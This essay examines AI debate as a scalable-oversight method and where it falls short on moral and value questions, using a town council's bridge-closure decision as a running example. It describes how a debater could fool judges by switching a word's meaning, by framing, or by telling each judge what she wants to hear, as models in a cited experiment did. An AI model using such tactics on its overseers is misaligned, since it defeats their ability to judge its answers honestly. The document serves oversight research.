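Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models debate without a judge. They used the 1,000 posts from early 2025 that most divided commenters on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Both models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's reasons and gave new verdicts, until they agreed or reached the limit of four rounds. Depending on the pair, the models never agreed on 9 to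 17 per cent of the posts.

When the models came to agree, it was often because one switched to the other's verdict. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash initially disagreed on about 460 posts and later agreed on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on only six posts, so at least 284 of the 290 agreements matched that first verdict. This made a difference to the people being judged, because GPT-4.1 had initially cleared 85 per cent of posters and Gemini only 51 per cent.

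When the models spoke in turn instead, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to conform, and its verdicts depended strongly on who had spoken first. A verdict on whether someone was to blame for a family quarrel could therefore depend on how a programmer had connected the models. Models that reached agreement also began to cite more of the same values. They may have persuaded each other, or adjusted their reasons to fit the new verdict. Newer models may be steadier, but without correct verdicts to check against, it would still be hard to say which arrangement worked better.

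### What a safety case has to assume

A 2025 safety case sketch by Marie Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covers only conceptual and empirical questions, leaving out value judgments. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and has learned through debate to answer honestly.

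One analysis of AI debate starts from an imaginary computation called M, which generates every possible argument and counterargument about a question and has a simulated human judge rule at the end of each line of argument. Running M would take too much computation, so the debaters follow one line at a time and try to reach roughly the answer M would give. Debate is therefore only as reliable as M's simulated judges.

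The safety case requires that people not be systematically wrong too often and that the model imitating them not systematically depart from what they would say, because systematic mistakes do not average out in training. Developers could test people in trial debates about mathematics, where the answers are known, but the results might not carry over to other subjects. No one knows how low the error has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the case, even without moral questions.

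M can also miss a debater who changes what a word means, because the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which has no cross-examination. Suppose Alice argues that closing the bridge is safer and that the town should do whatever is safer. She might use "safer" in the first claim to mean fewer deaths on the bridge, and in the second to mean fewer deaths overall, including on the longer road that drivers would have to take. Two judges could each approve one claim without noticing the switch. Alice would have many chances to do this with words like "fair", "harm" and "ordinary".

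The condition about judges also can't be tested on value questions until researchers choose what counts as the right answer. A judge's error is the distance between her answer and the right one, and the right one could be her own view on reflection, the answer her community's standards support, or the moral truth.

### Allowing for mistakes by the human

A post from the same institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for debates in which the human judge is usually right but wrong on some unknown questions. Bob may mark a small share of all possible questions, say 1 per cent, and replace the human's answers to them with his own. Alice can win only if her argument still holds after his changes.

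An argument based on many independent measurements might withstand Bob's challenge. But an argument for closing the bridge depends on a judgment about how much a prevented death is worth, and Bob could mark that question and reverse the answer. He could do the same to an argument for keeping the bridge open, so neither conclusion would be established. That would be an honest result, but it wouldn't help the council decide.

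A commenter asked how anyone could check the 1 per cent figure without knowing the correct answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers. If they can't, developers could raise the figure until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. This second method would find the highest figure at which the system is still useful, which may be lower than the share of questions people get wrong.

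Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include the human's slips in the calculation. A language model makes a claim, and a person tests it with a series of small checks, rejecting it as soon as one fails. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

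1 − c(1 − q)

If q is 0.5 and c is 0.95, this comes to 0.525, and a false claim passes five checks at most 4 per cent of the time. But each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all five is only 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule. An organiser can check entry by entry whether any speaker has two sessions at once. She could not use the method to check whether the schedule is "fair to junior speakers" unless someone first defined that phrase precisely, because they exclude statements that are neither true nor false. They point out that theorists of debate instead let the human's judgments define what is correct. The town council fits neither model well, because its members think they can be wrong about what a life is worth but have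 no agreed fact to check.

### Splitting the question

Defenders of debate could reply that most of a dispute about values is about facts, which debaters can settle first. Once they establish that closing the bridge would cost $5 million and prevent 0.4 deaths, the remaining question is whether preventing one death is worth $12.5 million. This helps because the council can stop discussing girders and lost trade.

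*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method in which models work together like parties in mediation. The models identified where they disagreed, examined the evidence, and either reached agreement or isolated the point their disagreement depended on. Weaker models judging the results were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after a standard debate.

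Those questions had right answers, so isolating the disputed point could bring a judge closer to one. In the bridge case, the disputed point is whether preventing a death is worth $12.5 million, and two impartial judges who have followed every argument can disagree about that. Li and colleagues, who designed the protocol for arguments that survive small errors, say that human verification is necessary because many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions. But their protocol treats the human's answer as correct, and in the bridge case two humans would give different answers.

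The debater who splits the question also chooses the wording. "Is $5 million too much to prevent 0.4 expected deaths?" and "Would you let someone die to save $12.5 million?" describe the same trade-off, but a judge might want the bridge open after hearing the first and closed after hearing the second. Holland and colleagues warn that debaters can influence a judge through the framing and order of true statements. Researchers can at least check a verdict on a factual question against the facts afterwards.

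Splitting causes a different problem with vague words. Everyone agrees that cracks from 36-ton trucks are ordinary wear. Alice claims that cracks from 100-ton trucks are too, because one extra ton never turns ordinary wear into something else. Under the usual rules, Bob has to name the false step among the 64 between 36 and 100. Whichever he picks, say from 61 tons to 62, the judge will probably agree with Alice that one ton makes no difference. Alice then wins, even though the judge would have rejected her conclusion if asked about it directly.

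Rules that let the debaters state probabilities would help. If each of the 64 steps independently has a 98 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 27 per cent. But somebody has to judge that 98 per cent is the right figure, because the contract does not state any probabilities.

### Answers that begin with "if"

Debaters could instead give a conditional answer, such as "close the bridge if preventing a death is worth more than $12.5 million to the town, and otherwise keep it open". The "if" clause states the premise needed to get from "is" to "ought", but no one has to accept that premise. Two judges with opposite values could both check this answer and agree that it is correct.

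The council still has to choose a figure. It could vote, although Arrow's theorem would apply if there were three or more options. Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system facing a real disagreement between people should look for an action that is reasonable either way, or hand the question back and do nothing in the meantime. A weight limit might satisfy both halves of the council. Doing nothing, though, would favor the half that wants the bridge to stay open.

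Conditional answers can also become too long to use. If ten yes-or-no questions of value affect the decision, a complete answer has to cover 1,024 combinations. The debaters must leave most of them out, and a debater who wants the bridge closed might not mention that the town promised residents a crossing. Bob can object to the omission, but the judge then has to decide whether promises matter enough to include, which is itself a value judgment.

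In a dispute about interpretation, the whole disagreement can be about which "if" clause is true. "If wear is ordinary whenever traffic causes it, the contractor pays" is correct, and so is "if wear is ordinary only when the designers expected it, the contractor does not pay". The council and the contractor could have written both sentences before the debate began.

### When two fair judges disagree

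Training makes this problem worse, because a debater has to be rewarded for its answer and may not be able to give a conditional one. Suppose 60 per cent of careful judges would close the bridge and 40 per cent would keep it open, and each debate is assigned to one of them at random. If the arguments change nobody's mind, a debater does best by always recommending closure, and its answer doesn't show that 40 per cent of judges disagree. If it can find out who the judge is, it does even better by telling each one what she wants to hear. The models in Carro's experiment did something similar when they read a description of the judge, even though they had not been trained to win debates.

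Developers could instead ask Alice to estimate what share of careful judges would close the bridge. Human raters could check this claim about people, as they could in the debate about the caffeine study. An honest Alice would answer "60 per cent". The council would then know how other people divided on the question, but it would still have to decide how much their opinion should count.
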